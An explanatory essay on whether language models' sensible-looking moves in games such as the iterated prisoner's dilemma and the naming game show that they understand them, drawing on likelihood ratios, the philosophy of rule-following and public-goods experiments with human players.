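# Whether plausible play shows that an AI model understands a game

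## Games, rules and what a model is given to play

In game theory, a game is any situation in which two or more players choose actions and each player's result depends on what the others choose. Chess is a game in this sense, and so is a price war between two petrol stations. Since the early 1950s, economists and psychologists have used small, simplified games to study how people cooperate, bargain and compete. In the last few years, researchers have started having large language models play the same games. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learned from a huge quantity of text to continue whatever text they receive. The researchers describe the game in words, ask the model for a move, and interpret the moves as signs of cooperativeness, strategic skill or bias.

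Each of those readings depends on the model having understood the game. Sensible-looking moves are poor evidence that it did, though explaining why first requires some vocabulary and two examples.

### What there is to understand

The *game mechanism* has four parts: the actions a player may take, how each action changes the game, what each player can see, and the reward for each outcome. A programmer must specify much the same things to make a game run on a computer, and an error in any of them makes the program run a different game. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write the rules of games as Python programs. Each program needed a definition of the state, a check for whether the game is over, and functions for the legal moves, how a move changes the state, what a player observes, and rewards. *Distilling Game Code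 World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same set of functions. An older notation, the Game Description Language, defines games with logical rules instead. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) explains its keywords, which include ones for the starting position, the legal moves, and the position that follows a move.

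The *game state* is everything about the present position or history that matters for what can happen next. In chess, that includes the board, whose turn it is and whether the king has moved, since a king that has moved may not castle. In poker, no single player sees the whole state, so a program needs a separate function for what each player observes. In the two games below, the state is mostly a record of who did what, plus whatever the players know about how many rounds remain.

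### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, tried this game on a pair of colleagues in early 1950, a hundred rounds in succession. The story about prisoners came afterwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Two players who cannot communicate choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, gave three language models the game with these payoffs, which are the usual ones:

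| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

The four values are T, the temptation to defect alone (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (0). Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. For the repeated game, researchers usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

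If the other player cooperates, you get 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting scores higher either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. The same scores apply to the other player, so two players who each try to maximize their own score will both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can do better by changing only their own action.

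Repetition changes the calculation because a defection now can lower your score later. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another one, and that your opponent plays Grim Trigger, cooperating until you defect and then defecting for ever. If you always cooperate, you expect 3/(1 − *p*) points. If you defect from now on, you get 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. *The Memory Curse* (2026) put a 99% chance of continuation in its prompts. At that value, with the payoffs in the table, always cooperating with Grim Trigger earns an expected 300 points, and always defecting earns 104.

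Cooperation is not necessarily the right answer. Against someone who always defects, the best reply is to defect every time. And if both players know which round is the last, there is an old argument against cooperating at all, called backward induction. In the last round there is no future to protect, so both defect. Then nothing done in the round before can influence the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning carries back to round one. People mostly don't play that way in long games, except near the end, and philosophers still argue about whether rational players would. The number of rounds, and whether the players know it, is therefore as much a part of the mechanism as the payoff table.

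### The naming game

Two players each pick a name from a list. If the names match, both gain 100 points; if they differ, both lose 50. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses single letters as the names. The two players always receive the same amount, so neither can exploit the other. The rules favour no letter over another, so a player has little to go on except what past rounds suggest about the partner. If the letters are F and J, F is the better choice exactly when you think your partner is more likely than not to pick F. If there are ten letters and both players choose at random, they match one time in ten and each lose 35 points a round on average.

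Ashery and colleagues ran this with populations of 24 copies of a model, paired at random for each interaction, and shared conventions formed. Their example prompt described a hundred-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and did not mention a population, so a model that understood its prompt perfectly would have understood a two-player game, although the software was running a game with 24 players. An experimenter has to judge comprehension against the rules the model received, which sometimes differ from the rules the software applies.

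### From rules to a prompt

An experimenter lets a language model play a game by describing the game in text, called the prompt. The prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* had three parts. The first was fixed and listed the two actions, the points for each of the four combinations, the number of rounds (100) and the objective, which was to collect as many points as possible in the long run. The second changed every round and gave the recent history, including each player's actions and points, some totals, and the current round number. The third contained the question of which action player A should play and the format for the reply, a short record with an action followed by a reason. Strictly speaking, the model was therefore advising a player. Ashery and colleagues likewise cast their model as an outside observer of the game, and researchers treat the advice as the move.

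The model returns its text, and the software around it, often called the *harness*, extracts the action. The harness then gets the opponent's action from a second model or a small program, looks up the points, adds the round to the history and sends a new prompt. In this setup the model retains nothing between rounds, so its only record of earlier play is the history in the prompt, which may be incomplete. Fontana and colleagues, for example, included only the ten most recent rounds.

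The harness also does some of the work that a human player would do mentally. Ashery and colleagues supplied the score after every round and the running total, because language models of that generation were bad at arithmetic. In *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), a program called the Game Master keeps the state of a word game, checks each reply against the rules and passes on only valid moves. If a model produces no valid move after several requests, the Game Master ends the game. The benchmark counts these aborted games separately from how well the model played the others. Many later studies of two-action games have not needed to make this distinction.

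Studies differ widely in how much they tell the model about the game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, replaced Cooperate and Defect with neutral labels such as Option J and Option F, and gave the model the full history and the total number of rounds. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) left the name of the game and the opponent's strategy out of the prompt. Its games lasted thirty rounds, but the model was told only that there was a good chance of another round.

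The prisoner's dilemma may be familiar to a model even when the prompt leaves out its name. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet very probably included the payoff table, the standard strategies and the standard advice. The model could reproduce what people usually do in the game without working anything out from the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that the words Cooperate and Defect mattered more than the payoffs in the four open models it examined. Critics have raised a similar objection to the naming game, although no textbook can tell a player which letter to pick. They argue that a population of models forming a convention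 may be reproducing experiments described in its training data, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026).

### Four descriptions of a move

A *legal* action is one that the rules allow. Choosing one can be difficult for models in board games, where Lehrach and colleagues report frequent illegal moves when models choose directly. The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, which are always legal and appear in the prompt, so a model can choose a legal action by copying a word.

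A *plausible* action is a legal action that some player who understood the game might have chosen. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, nearly every action is plausible. A player might cooperate out of trust or to encourage cooperation in the next round, and might defect out of caution, as punishment or out of greed. Fontana and colleagues concede that any sequence of the two actions could count as plausible. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as cooperating for the fiftieth time with an opponent who has never cooperated, when the objective is to score points.

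Whether an action is *successful* depends on what it earned, and a player can earn as much through luck or shared habit as through thought. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet as names, the models overwhelmingly picked A before they had any history, so two copies of such a model will usually match in the first round and gain 100 points each. A person who understood the game might also pick A, reasoning that the partner will find it the obvious letter, and get the same score. Nor does a low score show that a player misunderstands the game, since one who knows the payoff table thoroughly and opens with cooperation gets 0 if the opponent happens to defect.

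The fourth kind of action is *chosen because of the mechanism*, meaning that the rules, the payoffs and the present state helped to produce it, and that the player would have acted differently if any of these had differed in a way that mattered. Unlike the other three, this kind cannot be identified from the move and its result. The harness receives the same word, "Defect", whether the player has a fixed habit of defecting or has correctly calculated that defection dominates.

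### What researchers want from the moves, and what a misreading does to it

Some researchers have models play games as stand-ins for people in social simulations. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' cooperation with human records in the hope that small open models could make large simulations cheap and repeatable. Bin Tareaf describes the attraction as a laboratory without recruitment costs. Others want to measure strategic ability or character. Affonso collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a spread the paper attributes to different "strategic personalities". Fontana and colleagues suggest that simulated games might one day be used to audit whether a model's conduct agrees with principles of social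 cooperation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) treats it as an open question what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

A misread rule can spoil any of these uses without leaving an obvious sign. Suppose a model cares only about its own points but has swapped two cells of the table, so that it expects 0 for defecting against a cooperator and 5 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperation then looks like the dominant choice, earning 3 points instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector. The model would cooperate in every round out of self-interest, and an auditor would record an unusually generous player. A clearer prompt might turn it into a steady defector.

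In their supplement, Ashery and colleagues mention that models playing the naming game often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to hurt the other player's score. This is strange because both players always receive the same payoff, so neither can gain an advantage over the other. It may reflect some competitive tendency, but the simpler explanation is that the models mistook a cooperative game for a competitive one.

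Other cases are harder to interpret. In the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso takes this as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may just not be inclined to use backward induction. The model might also have failed to account for the tenth round being the last. The cooperation rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

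### What comprehension means here

*Comprehension* here means the ability to state the mechanism, track the state, predict what changes would do, and use all three to decide how to act. In the prisoner's dilemma, stating the mechanism includes saying that a lone defector gets 5 points. *Rule recall*, the ability to give the rules or payoffs correctly when asked, covers only this part. Tracking the state means knowing, in round 40, what the other player did in round 39 and what the scores are. Predicting what changes would do means seeing that if T fell from 5 to 2, defecting against a cooperator would earn less than cooperating, so the best reply would be to do whatever the other player does, much as in the naming game.

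The definition is about abilities and leaves aside whether a model has any inner experience of understanding. It also doesn't require perfect play. Howard Raiffa, who tried the prisoner's dilemma on people at about the same time as Flood and Dresher, reported that neither tutored nor untutored subjects played as backward induction prescribes, yet at least some of them probably understood the rules.

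Understanding a game has several parts, and a player can have some without the others. A player may recite the payoff table but lose count of the rounds, or count the rounds perfectly but never use the count when choosing a move. Each part is also a matter of degree. A model might track ten rounds reliably but fifty badly, or foresee how a smaller temptation payoff affects a single round but not how a shorter horizon affects a hundred-round game.

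## Why plausible moves do not show that a player understands

A player's moves can show that it has misunderstood a game only if some moves count as mistakes. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that almost no moves do in the prisoner's dilemma. Ashery and colleagues find the same problem in the naming game, where any letter on the permitted list is a plausible choice.

Suppose a player has misread the payoffs. An observer who sees only the moves can detect this if the player makes a move that nobody who had read the payoffs correctly would make. But if every permitted move is one that a well-informed player might choose, the observer will not notice the misreading.

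The results that Fontana and colleagues obtained are consistent with either understanding or misunderstanding the game. They paired each model with programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The model's moves had no effect on what these programs did next, so defecting earned more in every round. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every program except the one that always cooperated. It cooperated with that one almost every time, earning 2 points a round less than it would have by defecting. Llama 3 may have misread the payoff table. But a player who had read it correctly might also have cooperated, because the prompt didn't explain how the partner chose its moves, and it was reasonable to guess that a partner that had always cooperated would retaliate if betrayed.

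Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. Fontana and colleagues point out that such an explanation is a justification after the fact, which a model that has not understood the instructions can also make up. In their prompts and those of Ashery and colleagues, the model wrote its action before its reason, so the written reason could not have helped produce the action.

### Two players who pick the same letter

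Two hypothetical players each play the naming game with the letters F and J, in which a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50. Each is paired with a program that picks F in four rounds out of five, and both players know this.

Player A reads the payoffs and works out which letter earns more on average. F wins 100 points with probability 0.8 and loses 50 with probability 0.2, an average of 70. J averages −20, so A picks F. Player B is a *scripted player*, a simple program with a known rule of play. It does not use the payoffs and always picks its partner's usual letter, which here is also F.

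An observer who wants to know which player is at the keyboard can use the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed move if the player is A divided by its probability if the player is B. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Suppose each player picks the wrong letter, by its own standard, in 5% of rounds. Then F has a probability of 0.95 and J a probability of 0.05 whoever is playing, so the ratio is 1 for either letter. If the errors are independent, the observer multiplies the ratios of successive rounds, and the product stays at 1 however many rounds are played.

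If the payoffs are reversed, so that a match loses 50 and a mismatch earns 100, F averages −20 and J averages 70. A switches to J, and B keeps picking F. If the observer sees J, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A second J raises it to 19 × 19, or 361.

| What the observer sees | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds with the original payoffs, any moves | 1 |
| One reversed round: J | 19 |
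| Two reversed rounds: J, J | 361 |
| Two reversed rounds: J, F | 1 |
| One reversed round: F | 1/19 |

An observer who initially thought A and B equally likely would be 95% confident of A after one J and 99.7% confident after two. An observer who started at 100 to 1 in favour of B would be only 78% confident of A after two, and would want a third round. In either case, one reversed round does more to distinguish A from B than any amount of ordinary play, which is the reason to include a payoff reversal in any audit of a model's comprehension.

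More play helps test understanding when it puts the player in new conditions. Fontana and colleagues set Llama 2 against an opponent that always defected and kept the whole history in the prompt. The model was defecting consistently after five to ten rounds, but then its cooperation gradually rose again, and after round 50 it cooperated every time, which a ten-round study would have missed. The new condition was the longer history. When the researchers cut the history to the last ten rounds, the model kept defecting to the end.

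The reversal works as a test only if the partner is a program that keeps to its habit and the player knows this. Otherwise, two players who understood the new payoffs, and who each expected the other to stay with F, would both switch to J, match, and lose 50 points each. A player who foresaw this might stay with F, and the observer would mistake it for a copier.

A third player, C, ignores the rules and looks only at its last score. It repeats its letter if it gained points and switches if it lost points, a strategy game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift. With two letters and the original payoffs, C always plays whatever the partner chose last, so while the partner keeps choosing F, C makes the same moves as A and B. In the first reversed round, C's last score still comes from the old payoffs, so it picks F again and loses 50 points. It then switches to J, gains 100, and stays there. From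 the second reversed round onwards, C makes the same moves as A even though it ignores the new rules. Two reversed rounds in a row are therefore worth 361 against B but only 19 against C. To get 361 against both, the experimenter must start the second test from a fresh history with scores from the old payoffs.

The copying rule is close to what real models do. Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 chose between the letters Q and M. In its second interaction, the model picked the letter its partner had just used 95.1% to 99.7% of the time, depending on what had happened in the first. In the third, if the partner's letter had been the same both times, the model picked that letter at least 98.9% of the time. Both A and B would do this.

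Copying the partner's last letter describes the model's play less well after two mismatches in a row. By then the partner has played Q once and M once, and the model copied the more recent letter 85% of the time if it was M but only 45% of the time if it was Q. A strict copier would not do that, but the difference is still poor evidence that the model understands the game. With one of each letter on record, Q and M both average 25 points, so a player could lean towards M without lowering its average score. It could do so for the same unknown reason whether or not it had read the payoffs.

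### Many rules fit the same behaviour

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Wilfrid Sellars distinguished conforming to a rule from obeying it. A toddler who happens to push a bishop along a diagonal conforms to the rules of chess. To obey them, a player must have some grasp of them and move in order to do what they require. With the original payoffs, all of B's choices conform to the rule "choose the letter that earns more", but B is obeying a different rule.

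Sellars described a third possibility between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it. He argued that if learning a rule always meant obeying a further rule about how to apply it, nobody could ever start. Some behaviour, he proposed, occurs because it belongs to a pattern, even though the creature has no idea of the pattern. His example was the dance of a bee returning to the hive, in which each turn and wiggle occurs because it is part of the dance. A language model's moves in a familiar game could be of this kind. Training on many accounts of sensible play might leave it with habits that exist because they suit the game, while the payoffs in the current prompt have no effect on its moves.

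Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains two cases close to the experimenter's problem. In one, two members of a tribe that has no games sit at a board and go through the moves of a chess game, with the thoughts and feelings that normally accompany them. Anyone watching would say they were playing chess. Wittgenstein then asks whether we would still say so if they instead yelled and stamped their feet in a way that a set of rules could translate into chess moves.

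In the other case, a teacher trains a pupil to write number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When told to keep adding 2 past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. More exercises below 1000 would not have revealed the difference, just as more rounds with the original payoffs would not have revealed B.

Saul Kripke turned such cases into a sceptical argument in 1982, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out in detail. Imagine that you have never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

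x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, but they give different answers to 68 + 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Your past small sums therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and one larger sum can separate the two hypotheses. But that sum doesn't separate plus from a function that starts to differ from it at 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* remarks that since people are finite and numbers are not, there will always be some number larger than any you have dealt with. The sceptic can always repeat the argument with a function that differs from plus at that number.

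The same thing happens with payoffs. Player D follows a slightly better rule than B. It copies the partner's usual letter if matching earns points and avoids that letter if matching loses points, so it always passes the reversal test. We can catch D by restoring the original payoffs but raising the reward for matching on J to 600 points. F still averages 70, but J now averages 0.2 × 600 − 0.8 × 50 = 80, so A picks J while D picks F. Someone could then write a player E that passes this test too.

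This regress matters less to an experimenter than to a philosopher. Kripke's sceptic admits that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, and a teacher marking arithmetic homework doesn't need to rule it out. An experimenter does need to rule out copying, which takes less work than calculating from payoffs and earns well in ordinary play. Llama 3.1's record shows something very like it. A good test has to distinguish understanding from the simple rules that a model might really have learned, but it can ignore most other rules. Researchers have developed formal versions of this idea for models trained only on records of play, and experimental economists have had to deal with confused human players.

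Kripke asked what makes it true that you meant plus, which is a deeper problem than a shortage of evidence. He allowed any fact as an answer, including facts about your mind, and argued that none was enough. If he is right, looking inside the player doesn't automatically solve the problem, because an inner mechanism is also finite, and someone can always ask whether it is a sound mechanism for one rule or a faulty one for another.

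Wittgenstein's own answer was that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we show this grasp in what we call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he describes understanding a language as mastery of a technique. When someone says "Now I know how to go on", we judge whether the claim was justified by looking at what the person does next.

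### Whether the whole pattern is enough

That answer suggests a reply to the whole argument. Understanding a game may simply be responding correctly in every case that could arise, including those that never do. On this view, B does not understand the naming game because it would have picked F if the payoffs had been reversed, and this was true whether or not anyone tested it. B's behaviour across all possible cases would show whether it understands, but the experimenter has seen only a small sample and mistaken it for the whole.

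The philosopher Michael Dummett took a similar position about language. He wrote that if someone built a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of meaning as justifiably as we credit a human, however different its internal mechanisms were. This position has considerable merit because it explains why the reversed round is so informative and does not penalize a player for being built in an unfamiliar way.

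The best-known argument against inferring understanding from plausible play comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block rejects the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

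Block's counterexample is a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in that time. In the thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists all of those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and stores the list in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one, and prints the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, it picks one of the strings that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth. It can respond sensibly to anything, but the programmers thought of any clever puns it makes, and according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

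Such a machine isn't feasible for conversation, but someone could build one in an afternoon for the games in this literature. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, if a player always gives the same answer to the same history, only the opponent's past moves can vary. There is one possible record of those moves before round 1, two before round 2, four before round 3, and 512 before round 10, so a table with 1,023 entries covers every case. A careful strategist could fill it in, and a program that only looked up entries would then play exactly as the strategist would.

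Block expects to be accused of prejudice in favour of creatures like us, and he denies it. He agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information very differently. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor to count as intelligent, and that storing other people's answers is one of them. In another essay, Block notes that we already describe actions by their causes. The same series of motions may be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on its mental cause.

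*Behaviorism and psychologism*, an article by Hanoch Ben-Yami, rejects the counterexample. It argues that Block's machine fails to qualify as intelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, the machine does not behave like an intelligent speaker, and the counterexample does not refute the behavioural view. A question about the news might reveal the difference, since a machine with old recordings has no good answer to it. Block had considered this objection and was not persuaded, because a castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years would be no less intelligent.

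### Evidence that each view would accept

The dispute affects experiments less than one might expect. Someone who holds the behavioural view should be as dissatisfied with a hundred ordinary rounds as Block would be, because a hundred rounds with one set of payoffs show only a tiny part of the whole pattern. This person would want the experimenter to vary the payoffs, the partner, the number of rounds and the wording, choosing the changes by considering what a simple rule would do. The experimenter would then check that the model's moves changed when they should and stayed the same when they should. If the model passed enough of these tests, someone with the behavioural view would have no further question about its internal workings.

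Someone who agrees with Block would want the same tests, plus some evidence of how the model arrived at its moves. They would want to know whether the training data contained this very game with its answers, whether the model has some internal record of the payoffs, and whether its move changes when a researcher alters that record. Block doesn't require a player to work as humans do, so it may be enough to rule out stored answers and other ways of repeating text the model has seen.

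Behaviour can also help rule out a giant lookup table. A full table for a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries, far more than any model could store, so a model that plays well across a wide variety of long games cannot be looking up every position. But B's rule fits on one line, so the experimenter still needs the reversed payoffs to rule out a player like B.

Comprehension here means a set of abilities, which is closer to the behavioural view, and the 1,023-line table fails even by that definition. It has no line for a changed payoff and does not record the old payoffs. The two views would disagree only about a player that passed every test anyone could devise and then turned out to be a table. But the inner process matters in practice even to someone who doesn't care which view is right. A player that calculates from the rules can continue where a table's entries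 run out, so knowing which one produced the moves helps predict what will happen in the next untested game.

### Why winning helps, and what it leaves open

This problem is worst in games where no move is wrong. Chess has many wrong moves, and repeated wins are better evidence of understanding than plausible moves are. Suppose only one of the twenty legal moves in a position avoids defeat, and a player who understands the position finds it 95% of the time. A player who moves at random finds it 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 19, the same as for a reversed round in the naming game, and a single chess game may contain several such positions.

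That ratio compares understanding with random play, but the serious alternative explanations don't involve random moves. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two games are identical. He either wins one and loses the other or draws both, which guarantees him half the points against opponents who would beat almost anyone. He doesn't even need to know how the pieces move. Brilliant moves are about as likely from Jones as from a real grandmaster, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Starting one of the games from a different position would expose him within a few moves.

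Computers already play some chess endings the way Block's machine would, by looking up the best move in a complete table of positions with seven pieces or fewer. The table's moves are always correct for those positions. But if one rule changed, so that stalemate counted as a win, the table would still give the best moves under the old rules.

Results can also be too coarse to show a difference in play. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes auctions with a known best bid. In the standard one, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay if you do, so you can never do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Two models each took part in thirty trials, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, a perfect score for efficiency. One model bid its exact value in all thirty trials, while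 the other did so in only one and came close in the rest. Both models would get the same score if only the winner were recorded. The second model may have misunderstood the payment rule, or it may have understood the rule and not bothered to bid exactly.

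## How experimenters separate confusion from choice in human players

People misread games too. A volunteer who gives money away in an experiment may be generous or may have misunderstood the instructions, and the amount given can be the same either way. Since the 1990s, economists have designed experiments, mostly using the public-goods game, to estimate how much of this giving comes from generosity and how much from confusion.

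### The public-goods game

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, ran a typical version with groups of five players, who each received 60 tokens in every round. A token that you keep earns you 1 cent. A token that you put into a common fund earns half a cent for every player, including you. In the simplest cases, your earnings in cents are:

| | The other four contribute everything | The other four contribute nothing |
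|---|---|---|
| **You contribute everything** | 150 | 30 |
| **You keep everything** | 180 | 60 |

Contributing all your tokens costs you 30 cents whatever the others do, and gives each of them 30 cents. The game is in effect a five-person prisoner's dilemma, except that players can also contribute only some of their tokens. If all five care only about their own money, they contribute nothing and get 60 cents each, although they would get 150 cents each if they all contributed everything.

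Human players usually start by contributing about half their tokens, and by the tenth round they contribute only 15% to 25%. A player who contributes everything may know that this costs 30 cents and think it a fair price for giving four other people 30 cents each. But the instructions also said, truthfully, that everyone earns more from the fund when the group puts more in, and a hasty reader could take this as advice to contribute. Such a player compares the 150 cents each person earns if everyone contributes everything with the 60 cents each earns if nobody contributes, and overlooks the 180 cents they would earn by keeping their tokens while the others contribute.

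Andreoni noticed that the most profitable contribution in this game is zero, which is also the lowest possible, so every mistake by a self-interested player looks like generosity. If the most profitable contribution had been 30 tokens, some confused players would have given too little and others too much, and the average might have been about right.

### Taking away the reason to be kind

Andreoni divided 120 students equally among three conditions. In the standard one, players received what they had earned. In the second, he ranked the five members of each group by their earnings and paid them 95, 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents, from highest to lowest. These payments always add up to $4, so contributing cannot make the group richer and only lowers the contributor's rank. Anyone who still contributes is probably confused. In the third, he paid players in the standard way but told them their rank,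 to check whether knowing it was enough to change their behaviour.

| Condition | Tokens contributed | Decisions to contribute something |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 72% |
| Told their rank, paid as usual | 23% | 57% |
| Told their rank, paid by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni attributed the contributions from players paid by rank to confusion. He attributed the extra contributions from players who only saw their rank to kindness. The drop from 72% to 57% could come from either, so on average kindness explained between 43% and 67% of the decisions to contribute, and confusion between 33% and 57%. Confusion accounted for 81% in the first round and 14% in the last.

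These estimates are for groups and can be wrong about a particular person. One student who was paid by rank wrote that he had switched to contributing everything to "give others a chance", and the method counts him as confused. Paying by rank also makes the instructions more complicated, which may confuse people who would have understood the standard game. Both problems inflate the estimate of confusion.

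Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, removed the motive more simply. They put 20 students into ordinary groups of four and gave each of 32 others three computer players as partners. Before every round, these 32 saw a reminder that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, along with the total. Contributing could not help or influence anyone else. These students still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups, so Houser and Kurzban attributed 54% of the contributions in the human groups to confusion.

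That calculation assumes that people are equally confused in both conditions. They may be less confused with computers, because the incentives are easier to see, in which case 54% is too low. The figure could instead be too high, because some students may have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, and others may not have believed what they were told.

The two experiments led to different explanations of why contributions fall. Andreoni thought that in the later rounds kind players gave up when others did not respond. Houser and Kurzban concluded that players were simply becoming less confused. In their experiment, contributions fell from 46% to 14% of tokens with computers but only from 62% to 51% with people. Subtracting the computer figures from the human ones would mean that socially motivated giving rose from 16% to 37% as the game went on, but 52 students are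 a small sample for that conclusion. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, later separated the two explanations by varying whether 616 players saw their own payoffs or their partners' decisions. Seeing their own payoffs drove the decline, which favours learning as the explanation.

### Matching the contributions of a computer

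Many people contribute more when others do. Economists measure this with the strategy method, in which they ask each player how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group, from 0 to 20 tokens. About half the players roughly match the others' contributions, and economists have often taken these *conditional cooperators* to be motivated by fairness.

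Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, gave 72 players the usual instructions for groups of four. They then told them that computers would make the other three decisions at random and that nobody else would receive any money. About half the players were still conditional cooperators, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*.

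Matching a random number does not promote fairness. It could make sense in a game where the fund pays out only if the total reaches a threshold, because a player's best contribution would then depend on what the others give. In the real game, every token put into the fund returned 0.4 of its value to the contributor, so the most profitable contribution was always zero. The experimenters asked players whether the amount that maximizes a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute, and those who misunderstood tended to cooperate more. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said that many conditional cooperators seemed to think that being generous would make them money.

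In a larger experiment, 845 people completed the strategy method with both kinds of partner. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) reports that they contributed an average of 34% to people and 30% to computers, and that 76% were conditional cooperators with people and 69% with computers. Only 7% matched the contributions of people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would. This is a low estimate of how many people care about others, because it excludes anyone who gave a little to computers and more to people.

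Contributions to computers were 89% as large as those to people, against 54% in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. The later experiment's figure is probably higher partly because people had no chance to learn through repeated play. In the first round of Houser and Kurzban's game, contributions in the computer groups were 74% as large as those in the human groups, and by the last round they were 27% as large. Andreoni's 81% also comes from a first round, when people are probably most confused.

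### A price mistaken for a different kind of price

In public-goods experiments, nobody knows how kind the players are. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, avoided this problem by testing whether a standard procedure could recover a value they already knew.

The procedure, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, is supposed to reveal the lowest price you would accept for something. You name a price, and the experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as your price, you sell for the amount offered, which may be more than you asked for. If it is lower, you keep the object. Cason and Plott used a card that was worth exactly $2 to whoever held it.

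Your best price is $2, which is what the card is worth. If you name $3 and the offer is $2.60, you keep the card when you could have sold it for 60 cents more than it is worth. If you name $1 and the offer is $1.40, you sell it for 60 cents less than it is worth. No offer makes $1 or $3 a better price than $2. The same is true of every other price, so $2 is best however the offers are distributed.

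On their first attempt, 83% of subjects named a price more than 5 cents away from the card's value of $2, and 69% still did so after feedback and repetition, according to *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014). The prices tended to be too high, so an economist who did not know the card's value would have concluded that people were attached to it.

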